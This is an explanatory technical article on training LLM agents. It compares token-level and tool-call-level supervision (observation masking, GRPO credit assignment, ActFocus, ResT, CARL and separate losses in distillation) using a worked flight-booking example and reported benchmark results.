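# Supervising tool calls instead of tokens when training LLM agents

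## How an LLM agent is trained, and where the signal can thin out

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to software that executes part of what the model writes, such as a search query, a shell command, a move in a game or a request to a booking system. The rest, usually most of the output, is reasoning, which the model uses to work towards its next step and which no outside program acts on.

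Developers train LLM agents with methods inherited from ordinary language models. These methods work token by token, where a token is the word or piece of a word that a model generates at one step, and most of them weight every token equally. In 2025 and 2026, many researchers objected that only tool calls change anything outside the model, and that because these calls are short, a training signal spread evenly over tokens may do little to improve them. Tool-call-level supervision methods try to fix this by selecting, scoring or averaging whole tool calls. How serious the problem is depends on what the training formulas do with each token.

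### The parts of a trajectory

An agent works in turns, in which the model usually writes a thought, then an action, and then receives an observation from the environment. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces this loop to a prompting method called ReAct. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical format, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the action inside another, and the environment extracts only the action. An action sent to an external tool is a tool call, which *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes as a structured output that may contain the tool's name and its arguments. The tool executes the call and returns the result as text, which is in the model's context when the next turn begins. The whole sequence, up to success or failure, is a trajectory (or rollout).

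*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts the length of real trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns. It cites one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

Suppose an agent has to book a flight for a given day and takes two turns to do it. In the first turn, it searches correctly and gets back a list of flights. In the second, it gets the date wrong while reasoning about the list and books a flight for the wrong day.

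| | Reasoning tokens | Tool call | Call tokens | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 90 | flight search | 10 | yes |
| Turn 2 | 280 | booking | 20 | no, wrong date |

The two calls make up 30 of the 400 tokens the agent wrote, or 7.5%. These proportions are realistic. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of reasoning before tool calls, reports averages of 623, 302 and 161 reasoning tokens per call in three training sets, compared with 185 here. The 7.5% share is also within the range of action shares that He and colleagues counted.

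### Why observations stay out of the loss

The 400 tokens don't include the list of flights. The list is also part of the trajectory, and may well be longer than anything the agent wrote, but agent training normally excludes observations such as this one from the loss (the number that training minimizes) because the model didn't write them. A training step raises or lowers the probability of particular tokens, so training on the flight list would teach the model to predict the contents of an airline's database.

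*VerlTool* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for training tool-using agents, describes observation tokens as "off-policy" because they come from a source other than the model under training. Learning from them can destabilise the model. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains agents to query databases, also warns about memorisation, because a loss on returned rows rewards the model for reciting them.

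An observation excluded from the loss stays in the context, and the model still conditions on every word of it because the next turn has to draw on it. Developers exclude observations with a mask, a row of ones and zeros as long as the trajectory, with a zero at each observation token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises building the mask segment by segment as the trajectory grows and multiplying both the supervised loss and the reinforcement-learning loss by it. *MaskSearch* (2025) trains search agents with both supervised and reinforcement learning, and masks the retrieved text in both.

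Leaving the mask out does measurable harm. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions using a search engine, once with retrieved text masked and once without. The masked version had an average exact-match score of 0.431 over seven datasets, compared with 0.343 for the unmasked version, and scored higher on all seven. In *Tool-Star* (2025), which trained an agent with several tools, the reward quickly collapsed to -1 without the mask. Each result comes from a single small model, but masking doesn't seem controversial. *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model* (2025) mentions an optional extra loss on observations but leaves it out of every result it reports.

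Token-level training of agents already treats some tokens differently from others. The disputed schemes also distinguish between tokens that the model itself wrote.

### Three objectives, computed token by token

For all of them, we can write the trajectory as one long string, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $c_t$ is everything before it (the task, earlier reasoning and calls, and observations). $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to $y_t$ given $c_t$. The mask $m_t$ is 1 where the model wrote the token and 0 where the environment did, so $N=\sum_t m_t$ is the number of tokens the model wrote, which is 400 in the flight example.

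Supervised fine-tuning starts from recorded trajectories that solved their task, and trains the model to reproduce them. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$$

A loss term is large when the model gave the recorded token a low probability, and training reduces the average of all the terms. In a demonstration shaped like the flight attempt but with the right date, 370 of the 400 terms are for reasoning tokens. If the date in the booking takes up four tokens, it accounts for 1% of the terms, though it probably matters more than that to the customer.

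On-policy distillation has a student model write the trajectory itself, after which a teacher model, usually a larger one, scores the student's tokens. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_t m_t\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid c_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}$ is an average over trajectories that the student generates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ: $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, where the sum is over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is called "reverse" when the student is the first argument, $p$. It penalizes the student for putting probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, but only slightly for neglecting some of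 the teacher's alternatives.

The full sum over the vocabulary takes too much memory in training, so Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Muted Distillation*, keep only the token that the student actually wrote. Each token then has its own advantage, a number for how much better or worse it was than expected:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid c_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)$$

A positive value makes the token more likely next time, and a negative value makes it less likely. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the same log-ratio a dense reward because every token receives a value.

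This shortcut has a drawback for agents. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the single-token estimate is unbiased for one position with its context held fixed, but generally biased for the whole sequence because it omits the log-ratios of later tokens. If a search query causes the agent to make a mistake three turns later, the query is therefore not penalized for that mistake. Its training signal depends only on the probability the teacher assigns to the query itself.

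Reinforcement learning replaces the teacher with a reward, often just 1 for success and 0 for failure at the end. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) makes $G$ attempts at the same task and compares their rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. Attempt $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)+\delta}$$

where std is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The loss is

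$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_t m_{i,t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

The index $i$ on $m$ and $N$ marks the attempt. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the attempt. It starts at 1 and drifts as training proceeds. The clip function limits it to the range between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, so with $\epsilon=0.2$ a token with a negative advantage stops being pushed down once its probability has fallen by a fifth. Jin and colleagues use this form with the observation mask and an added penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Other versions average over the tokens of all attempts together, which gives a long attempt more weight than a short one.

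$A_i$ has no index $t$, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose the agent tries the flight task four times and earns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the attempt with the wrong date has an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. (Code that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gives −0.87.) All 400 tokens in that attempt get −1, including the ten tokens of the correct flight search.

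This sharing is specific to GRPO and its relatives. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO takes its clipped loss, also trains a value function to predict the reward from each position, and so gives each token a different advantage. Those predictions may not be accurate over a long trajectory.

### Four things people mean by dilution

The most common complaint is that tool calls make up too few of the tokens. He et al. argue that when every token has equal weight, reasoning dominates the gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters) because it has the most tokens. In the flight example, the wrong booking supplies 5% of the terms in the loss and the search supplies 2.5%.

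The calls' share of the update may not be exactly 7.5%, however, because a token that the model already predicts with near certainty produces almost no gradient. Much of the reasoning is predictable in this way, but so are the brackets and argument names in a call. More fundamentally, a signal that reaches the reasoning is not obviously wasted, since the date went wrong somewhere in those 280 tokens and the booking only copied the mistake.

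Removing all 370 reasoning tokens from the loss would still leave the search with its −1, because one reward covers every call. Zhang's survey describes the same problem at full scale, where a single wrong call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. GRPO partly corrects this. If all four attempts ran the same search, its tokens receive +1, +1, −1 and −1, which roughly cancel when the attempts are of equal length, so on average the search is neither rewarded nor punished. But in any one batch, the wordings differ slightly and there are only a handful of attempts, so the search receives mostly noise. Zhang calls the shared advantage a crude approximation that still works for shorter trajectories, which seems fair.

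Averaging the loss over tokens also gives longer calls more weight. Suppose each call has been assigned the right credit, +1 for the search and −1 for the booking, and only call tokens enter the loss. The average over tokens is (10 × 1 − 20 × 1)/30, or −1/3, because the 20-token booking counts twice as much as the 10-token search. Averaging within each call first gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the two calls count equally. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) identifies this coupling between credit and length in the standard token average. The imbalance can be much larger than in the flight example, since a call that writes a file may run to hundreds of tokens. The equal weighting applies only to the number that enters the loss, and Ma and colleagues note that their correction does not equalise the direction or size of the gradients.

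In distillation, the teacher's correction can be weak where the tool call begins, a problem that counting tokens would not reveal. The teacher scores the call with the student's reasoning in its context. Suppose that reasoning has just led to the wrong date for a booking, and the student gives that date a probability of 0.9. With the reasoning in its context, the teacher might give the date a probability of 0.8, for an advantage of log(0.8/0.9), or about −0.12. Without the reasoning, it might give the date 0.05, for an advantage of about −2.9.

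Those probabilities are invented, but Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with an untrained 4-billion-parameter student and a 397-billion-parameter teacher. Over the first eight tokens after the reasoning, the divergence averaged about 0.10 per token when the teacher's context included the reasoning and 0.35 when it didn't. They take the lower figure to mean that the teacher corrects the action less. However, the higher figure may be partly due to missing information, since a teacher without the reasoning will also diverge from the student on good actions whose justification is missing from its context. The eight tokens can also include ordinary prose before the command.

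Some of these problems occur only under certain training objectives. Supervised fine-tuning on correct demonstrations has no final reward to spread over the calls, and plain GRPO has no teacher. The imbalance in numbers and the advantage of long calls can occur under all three objectives.

### Where the unit can change

A training scheme can shift supervision from tokens to tool calls by changing three parts of these formulas. It can change how much each token contributes to training, by setting $m_t$ to zero on the reasoning tokens or replacing it with a weight. It can change how it estimates credit, by giving each call its own advantage or having a teacher judge the call in a different context. Or it can change how it averages the loss, for instance by taking the mean within each call before the mean over calls.

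These choices are independent, and published methods combine them differently. For example, *ToolOPD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives each call its own weight, derived from a summary that the teacher writes after the outcome is known, but does not change the averaging.

| Scheme | Tokens that train the model | Credit | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | all that the model wrote | one advantage per attempt | over tokens |
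| He and colleagues | all, with less weight on reasoning | unchanged | over weighted tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | only those after the reasoning | teacher's score with reasoning hidden | over tokens |
| Zhao and colleagues (distillation part) | action tokens | one weight per call | over action tokens |
| Ma and colleagues | all, with reasoning in a separate term | one credit per call, divided among its tokens | within each call, then over calls |

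Changing which tokens are trained can also mean training less on the tool calls. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) drops the loss on action tokens in a random share of training samples and keeps it on the reasoning, on the theory that too much supervision of actions teaches the model to go straight from the prompt to an action.

The label "tool-call-level" can mislead on one further point. A language model has no separate probability for a call as a unit. For a call $a$ made of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_L$ in context $c$,

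$$\log \pi_\theta(a\mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(a_k\mid c, a_{<k})$$

where $a_{<k}$ stands for the tokens of the call before position $k$. The gradient for a call is therefore a sum of gradients for tokens, however the scheme arrived at the call's credit. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, the weight for a call multiplies a masked token loss, and a 20-token booking with the same weight as a 10-token search still contributes twice as many terms.

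*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) labels each token as reasoning or tool use and points out that standard training updates the same parameters from both kinds. An update computed only from the booking can therefore improve or harm how the model reasons about dates.

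## Giving tool-call tokens more weight in reinforcement learning

The most direct way to compensate for the shortage of call tokens is to multiply each token's term in the loss by a weight that is larger for calls than for reasoning, leaving the reward and the advantages unchanged. How much this should help depends on how much of the gradient already comes from calls, which may be very different from their share of the tokens.

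### Splitting the gradient

The loss is a sum over tokens, so its gradient divides into a part from the reasoning and a part from the actions. For one attempt, leaving out the clipping, He and colleagues write it in this form:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_t w_t}\Big[\underbrace{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{reasoning}} w_t A_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)}_{\text{reasoning part}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{actions}} w_t A_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)}_{\text{action part}}\Big]$$

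Standard PPO and GRPO set the weight $w_t$ to 1 for every token. In the flight example, the reasoning part has 370 terms and the action part has 30. The calls therefore make up 7.5% of the terms, but their share of the gradient may be different because the terms vary in magnitude and direction.

The less probable a token was, the longer its term tends to be. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the model wrote a token with probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p$ with respect to that token's logit, and $-q$ with respect to the logit of any other token with probability $q$. The other tokens' probabilities add up to $1-p$, so the gradient with respect to all the logits has a length between $1-p$ and $\sqrt{2}(1-p)$. For a closing bracket with a probability of 0.99, this gradient is about a fiftieth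 as long as for a word with a probability of 0.5. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives bounds on this effect for every layer of the network, and finds in experiments that the length of a token's gradient over all parameters is roughly proportional to $1-p$.

Suppose the flight agent gives its reasoning tokens an average probability of 0.9 and its call tokens 0.7. The lengths add up to about 37 for the reasoning and 9 for the calls, so the calls' share is 20%. But if the calls only copy decisions already made in the reasoning, with an average probability of 0.98, their share is only 1.6%.

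Direction matters at least as much. If 370 reasoning terms of equal length pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would be only about 19 times as long as one of them (the square root of 370), while 30 call terms that all pointed the same way would add up to 30. Terms can also oppose each other. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares the gradient from certain groups of tokens with the full gradient. Tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient 409% as long as the full one, and tokens above 0.8 produced one 50% as long. If these are plain sums, a part can be four times as long as the whole only because the other tokens pull against it. (If each group is averaged over its own tokens, a small group would look large for that reason alone.)

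Some of the reasoning adds only noise, as the correct flight search does under GRPO. For example, whether the agent writes "let me check" or "I'll check" may have no effect on the booking, but training still updates that choice, and the updates cancel out only over many attempts.

With unlimited attempts, equal weights would be right. Apart from GRPO's normalizations, the equally weighted sum is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward, and unequal weights generally bias it. The argument for unequal weights is that real batches are small, so accepting some bias to reduce noise may be worthwhile, but this has to be tested experimentally.

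### ActFocus

In May 2026, He and colleagues proposed a weighting method called ActFocus and tested it in four environments. Three are small puzzles: Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole) and Sudoku on a 4×4 grid. The fourth, WebShop, is a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product that matches a request and buys it.

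Before training, actions made up between 2.6% of the agents' output, on FrozenLake with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 15.3%, on Sudoku with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. On WebShop, the closest of the four tasks to ordinary tool use, the share was 7.3% with the 3-billion-parameter model, almost the same as in the flight example.

He and colleagues then tried to find out where in the output the useful training signal was. They measured each token's "energy" under a frozen copy of the model from before training:

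$$E_t = -\log\sum_{v}\exp(f_{t,v})$$

where $f_{t,v}$ is the logit that the frozen model gives to vocabulary token $v$ at position $t$. They interpret low energy as confidence and high energy as uncertainty. This is only roughly right, because adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 and leaves every probability unchanged. He and colleagues regard the sensitivity to scale as an advantage, since the size of the logits may carry information that the probabilities lose.

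For each starting prompt, they ran a group of attempts and calculated the variance of the rewards. A high variance means the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Only such prompts are much use to GRPO, because it gives every attempt an advantage of zero if all the rewards are the same. They then measured the rank correlation between average energy and reward variance across prompts. It was 0.537 for action tokens, but indistinguishable from zero for reasoning tokens and for the whole response. They call this concentration of signal in the actions the "action bottleneck".

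The correlation is a proxy for training signal. Prompts on which the frozen model is unsure of its moves tend to have mixed outcomes, but the correlation doesn't measure gradients or show that training on the moves improves them. It also comes from only one environment, Sokoban, and one model, with 3 billion parameters. Responses there average 202 tokens, about 194 of them reasoning, so averaging could easily hide a few decisive reasoning tokens.

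ActFocus turns the observation into a rule:

$$w_t = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{for reasoning tokens}\\[2pt] 1+\beta\,\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\dfrac{E_t-\mu_E}{\sigma_E}\right) & \text{for action tokens}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the mean and standard deviation of energy over the action tokens in the batch, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main experiments all use $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$, so each reasoning token has a weight of 0.1 and each action token has a weight between 1 and 1.5 that increases with its energy.

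In the flight example, a weight of 0.1 makes the 370 reasoning tokens count as much as 37 tokens at full weight. Ignoring the energy term, the calls' share of the total weight rises from 7.5% to 44.8% (30 of 67). The rule doesn't change the advantages, however, so it also amplifies any errors in the credit assigned to the calls. Under GRPO, the correct flight search still gets an advantage of −1 because the booking failed, and its share of the total weight rises from 2.5% to 14.9%.

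He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, for 100 steps on WebShop and 200 steps in the other environments. The table gives success rates in percent for the larger model in each environment. The rate with uniform weights is on the left of each arrow, and the rate with ActFocus is on the right. WebShop's rates are for strict success, which requires the agent to buy an item that matches the request.

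| Environment and model | PPO, final | GRPO, final | GRPO, best during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3B | 26.2 → 37.5 | 0.0 → 23.2 | 17.8 → 23.2 |
| FrozenLake, 3B | 16.6 → 27.0 | 12.5 → 6.8 | 26.2 → 19.1 |
| Sudoku, 1.5B | 81.2 → 95.7 | 15.8 → 79.5 | 70.9 → 80.9 |
| WebShop, 3B | 22.7 → 36.7 | 14.1 → 51.6 | 44.9 → 51.6 |

With PPO, ActFocus performed best in every environment at both model sizes. The largest gain was on Sudoku with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 16.2% to 81.4%. Responses were also shorter or more stable in length than with uniform weights, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains.

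ActFocus's gains with GRPO are larger at the end of training, mostly because GRPO with uniform weighting collapsed. On Sudoku, the uniform version reached 70.9% and then fell to 15.8%, so ActFocus led by 10 points at the best checkpoints but by 64 at the final ones. At the best checkpoints, ActFocus gained 5 to 10 points in three of the environments and lost 7 on FrozenLake. It therefore seems to stabilize GRPO more than it raises peak performance. It also can't create a training signal where there is none, as GRPO with the smallest model never solved a Sudoku under either weighting.

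The ablations on WebShop, using PPO and the 3-billion-parameter model, separate the two halves of the rule:

| Weights | Strict success |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 22.7% |
| Reasoning at 0.1, actions all equal ($\beta=0$) | 29.7% |
| Full method ($\beta=0.5$) | 36.7% |
| Stronger energy term ($\beta=1$) | 39.8% |
| Strongest energy term ($\beta=2$) | 25.4% |

Lower weights on reasoning account for half of the 14-point gain, and energy for the other half. The second half is less certain. Each rate comes from 256 test episodes, so if we treat the two sets of episodes as independent, the step from 29.7% to 36.7% is only about 1.7 standard errors. It also depends on energy in particular. When He and colleagues replaced energy with the entropy of the same frozen model, a more standard measure of uncertainty, success was 30.9%, barely better than treating all action tokens alike. With the training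 model's own surprise at each token, it was 26.2%. (One figure in their results is also inconsistent: they list a peak of 30.5% for the full method on WebShop, which is lower than its final score.)

Reasoning tokens still need to contribute to the gradient. Training with $\alpha=0$, which removes their contribution, eventually collapsed. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.1 on Sokoban and 0.3 on WebShop. He et al. suggest that Sokoban needs a smaller contribution because the model's spatial reasoning is already good enough, while a WebShop agent has to keep improving how it rewrites queries and compares products.

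One of the paper's examples makes the Sokoban explanation doubtful. The player is directly above a box, and the target is further down the same column, so moving down twice solves the puzzle. The model writes that the target is above the player, then moves right and up. If reasoning like this is common, the near-zero correlation between reasoning tokens and success comes from poor reasoning and may be limited to small models. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and the largest version tested has 3 billion parameters. A stronger agent may make its decisions in the reasoning and only copy them into the tool call, in which case a weight of 0.1 on reasoning tokens would suppress the training signal where the decisions are made.

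### ResT

*ResT* (ICLR 2026) also begins with more weight on the calls, but raises the weight of the reasoning as training goes on. Lin, Wang and colleagues tested it on actual tool calls, with function names and arguments.

Their argument is about variance. Let $H_t=-\sum_v p_{t,v}\log p_{t,v}$ be the entropy of the model's prediction at position $t$, which is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads probability over more tokens. The expected squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits is $1-\sum_v p_{t,v}^2$, which is at most $1-e^{-H_t}$. Uncertain positions can therefore make the gradient noisier. The variance of the weighted gradient has the upper bound

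$$\text{Var}(g)\le \mathbb{E}[A^2]\sum_t b_t w_t^2$$

where $b_t$ combines $1-e^{-H_t}$ with how strongly the logits at that position respond to the parameters. If the weights have to average 1, the bound is smallest when each $w_t$ is proportional to $1/b_t$.

Calculating $b_t$ takes a lot of compute, so Lin and colleagues keep only the entropy and average it over four regions of the output: format tags, tool names, arguments and reasoning. The starting weight of a region is proportional to $1/(1-e^{-H})$ or $1/H$, where $H$ is the region's average entropy. If reasoning had an average entropy of 0.5 and tool names had 0.05, the first formula would give a tool-name token about eight times the weight of a reasoning token.

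The weights then follow a schedule during training. Tool names keep the maximum weight throughout, while format tags lose weight and arguments and reasoning gain it. This is meant to teach the model to produce a valid call before it learns what the call should contain.

Low variance alone does not justify a choice of weights, because the tokens with the least variance are often those the model already predicts, so it has little left to learn from them. Lin and colleagues also state that the weighting keeps the gradient unbiased, but weights that differ between tokens generally change its expected direction. ResT gives less weight to uncertain regions, while ActFocus gives more weight to the uncertain tokens within an action. The two methods have in common only that calls start out with more weight than reasoning.

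The training data suits this approach because Lin and colleagues split each dialogue into single steps and reward each step by comparing its call with a reference call. The names and arguments therefore largely determine the reward, and later calls cannot affect the credit an earlier call receives.

The ResT experiments used Qwen3 models trained on 4,000 examples and tested on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks sequences of function calls. ResT scored higher than GRPO at all four sizes: 16.0% versus 14.5% at 1.7 billion parameters, 50.4% versus 41.6% at 4 billion, 40.1% versus 36.0% at 8 billion, and 44.3% versus 38.9% at 14 billion. The abstract reports the gain at 4 billion, which was 8.76 points. However, that model scored 48.0% before this training, so GRPO made it worse and ResT improved it by 2.4 points. That starting score also explains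 most of the ResT-trained model's narrow lead over GPT-4o, a 2024 model that scored 50.0%.

The ablations use API-Bank, a benchmark of tool calls in dialogues with 597 test cases:

| Accuracy on API-Bank | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.65% | 65.33% | 66.50% |
| ResT | 64.99% | 68.68% | 70.69% |
| ResT, no gradient from reasoning | 62.98% | 64.49% | 66.33% |
| ResT, constant weights | 61.14% | 67.84% | 65.83% |
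| ResT, no reward scaling | 64.15% | 64.15% | 64.15% |

When the reasoning tokens contribute no gradient, the 8-billion-parameter model loses 4.36 points, and ResT falls slightly below plain GRPO at all three sizes. With constant weights, the same model loses 4.86 points, and ResT does worse than GRPO at two of the three sizes. Extra weight on calls therefore doesn't explain ResT's advantage by itself. ResT beats GRPO only when the model also trains on its reasoning, and at two of the sizes only when the weight on reasoning grows during training.

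These differences may be partly noise. With 597 test cases, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 2.7 points if we treat their results as independent. ResT also multiplies all rewards by a factor that shrinks during training, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a factor common to the whole group cancels out almost exactly. Removing it should change very little, yet in the reward-scaling ablation, accuracy at 8 billion parameters fell by 6.54 points. Either the code differs from the published formula, or accuracy varies by several points between training runs by chance.

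### CARL

Weighting tokens by region treats all calls in a trajectory alike, although some matter far more than others. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains only on the steps where the agent's choice is likely to affect the outcome. It treats a whole turn as one action, including the reasoning, which averages 800 to 960 tokens for the paper's reasoning model. CARL therefore selects among turns and doesn't separate a call from the reasoning before it.

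To find out how many turns matter, Shen and colleagues took 294 points from a search agent's attempts at 70 questions. At each point they sampled several alternative turns, let the agent finish each attempt by always choosing its most probable token, and measured the standard deviation of the final rewards. At more than half of the points, the choice of turn made almost no difference to the reward. At around 10%, the standard deviation was above 0.4, which for a reward of 0 or 1 means that at least a fifth of the alternatives succeeded and at least a fifth failed. Turns in which the agent chose a search query or a web page mattered more than turns in which it summarized a result or gave the answer, and early turns tended to matter more than late ones.

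Repeating this test throughout training would take too much compute, so CARL uses the entropy of the agent's choice of turn as a stand-in, estimated from the average log-probability per token of sampled turns. Critical points tended to have higher entropy than other points, but the two groups overlapped a lot. If one point were drawn at random from each group, the critical one would have the higher entropy about 71% of the time.

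CARL starts with a few complete attempts and then branches new ones off them, preferring to branch at points with high entropy and few branches so far. The value of each point is the average value of the points that follow it, and a turn's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. Only turns with at least one sampled alternative enter the loss.

In the flight example, suppose CARL branches after the search, with one branch booking the right date and the other the wrong date. The value before the booking is 0.5, so the correct booking turn gets +0.5 and the wrong one gets −0.5. The search has no alternative, so CARL leaves it out of the update, whereas GRPO gives it −1. All 300 tokens of the wrong booking turn get the same −0.5, including the reasoning where the date went wrong.

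Shen and colleagues compared CARL with GRPO on seven question-answering datasets, using F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model and up to 32 turns, CARL averaged 59.2 F1 to GRPO's 57.4 and used 72% fewer turns for updates. CARL also raised average F1 from 46.3 to 48.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model without long reasoning, and from 33.3 to 34.0 for a 3-billion-parameter one. CARL reduces computing time by less than it reduces the number of turns used for updates, because the agent still has to generate the attempts. With up to 10 turns, CARL took 404 GPU hours and GRPO took 423, though a lighter version of CARL matched GRPO's accuracy in 253.

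Most of CARL's benefit seems to come from better credit assignment. With up to 10 turns, CARL scored 58.4 and GRPO 57.0. When Shen and colleagues kept CARL's credit assignment but trained on every turn, the score was 57.5, so leaving out the uncritical turns added 0.9 points. When they trained only on critical turns but gave each the final reward of its attempt, the score dropped to 52.9, well below GRPO. They repeated the evaluation with four random seeds and found CARL's lead over GRPO statistically significant, but this doesn't measure how much the result varies between training runs.

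CARL also kept the agent's choices more varied than GRPO did, which Shen and colleagues credit for its better results on two of three unfamiliar benchmarks. ResT made the choices less varied, with about half of GRPO's entropy by the end of training, and Lin and colleagues consider that a sign of stability. Entropy therefore doesn't seem to be a reliable sign of whether the tool calls are getting better training.

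Shen and colleagues acknowledge that using uncertainty to find important decisions can miss those where the agent is confidently wrong. If the flight agent gives the wrong date a probability of 0.9, the entropy is low, so CARL is unlikely to branch there and may never try the right date. They expect CARL to do worse than GRPO in such cases, and recommend that weak agents first learn the basics from supervised fine-tuning.

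## Separate losses for reasoning and tool calls when imitating demonstrations

Weak agents rarely succeed by trial and error, so developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning on successful trajectories. This removes part of the credit assignment problem, because a correct flight search no longer gets a −1 for a later mistake. But tool calls still make up only a small share of the tokens, and one way to address this is to compute separate losses for reasoning and tool calls.

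### Cutting up a demonstration

The first step is to label every token as reasoning, action or observation. Agents usually write in a fixed template, so simple rules can find the boundaries. *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) turns the labels into three masks, $m^r_t$, $m^a_t$ and $m^o_t$, exactly one of which is 1 at each position. The reasoning mask covers reasoning from all turns, the action mask covers all actions, and observations are excluded from the loss as usual.

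The template separates reasoning from the tool call, but the reasoning often ends with a draft of the call. Training on that draft is effectively training on the call, even though the draft is labeled as reasoning. Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, search for such drafts and supervise only the reasoning before them.

Let $\mathcal{L}_r$ be the average loss per reasoning token and $\mathcal{L}_a$ the average loss per call token. For a flight demonstration with the right date, the standard token average is

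$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \frac{370}{400}\mathcal{L}_r + \frac{30}{400}\mathcal{L}_a = 0.925\,\mathcal{L}_r + 0.075\,\mathcal{L}_a$$

Normalizing each span separately means dividing each loss by its own number of tokens before adding them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \mathcal{L}_r + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_a$$

With $\lambda=1$, the calls' share of the weight rises from 7.5% to 50%, and each call token counts about 12 times as much as a reasoning token (370/30). The date's four tokens rise from 1% of the weight to 6.7%.

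This balance doesn't depend on how much the expert writes. If the demonstration had 3,000 reasoning tokens, the calls would have 1% of the weight in the token average but still 50% in the separated loss. Within the call loss, longer calls still get more weight.

### Structured Agent Distillation

Liu and colleagues distil large agents into smaller ones. The teacher writes the trajectories, and the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each token. The two losses are

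$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoT}}=\sum_t m^r_t\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Act}}=\sum_t m^a_t\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

and the total is their sum, with a weight of 1 on each. The teacher is the first argument of the divergence here, so the student is penalized most for neglecting tokens that the teacher considers likely.

The method was tested on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), HotPotQA (questions that require several lookups) and WebShop. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the student models, averaged over five runs. The rate with token-level distillation is on the left of each arrow.

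| Student and teacher | ALFWorld | HotPotQA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120M, from GPT-2 1.5B | 39.4 → 43.7 | 48.3 → 52.8 | 36.7 → 41.2 |
| 760M, from GPT-2 1.5B | 60.2 → 64.8 | 69.1 → 73.1 | 57.0 → 61.5 |
| OPT-6.7B, from OPT-13B | 62.8 → 67.1 | 69.7 → 73.9 | 58.6 → 63.8 |
| Orca2-7B, from Orca2-13B | 66.3 → 70.5 | 74.8 → 78.6 | 61.7 → 66.2 |

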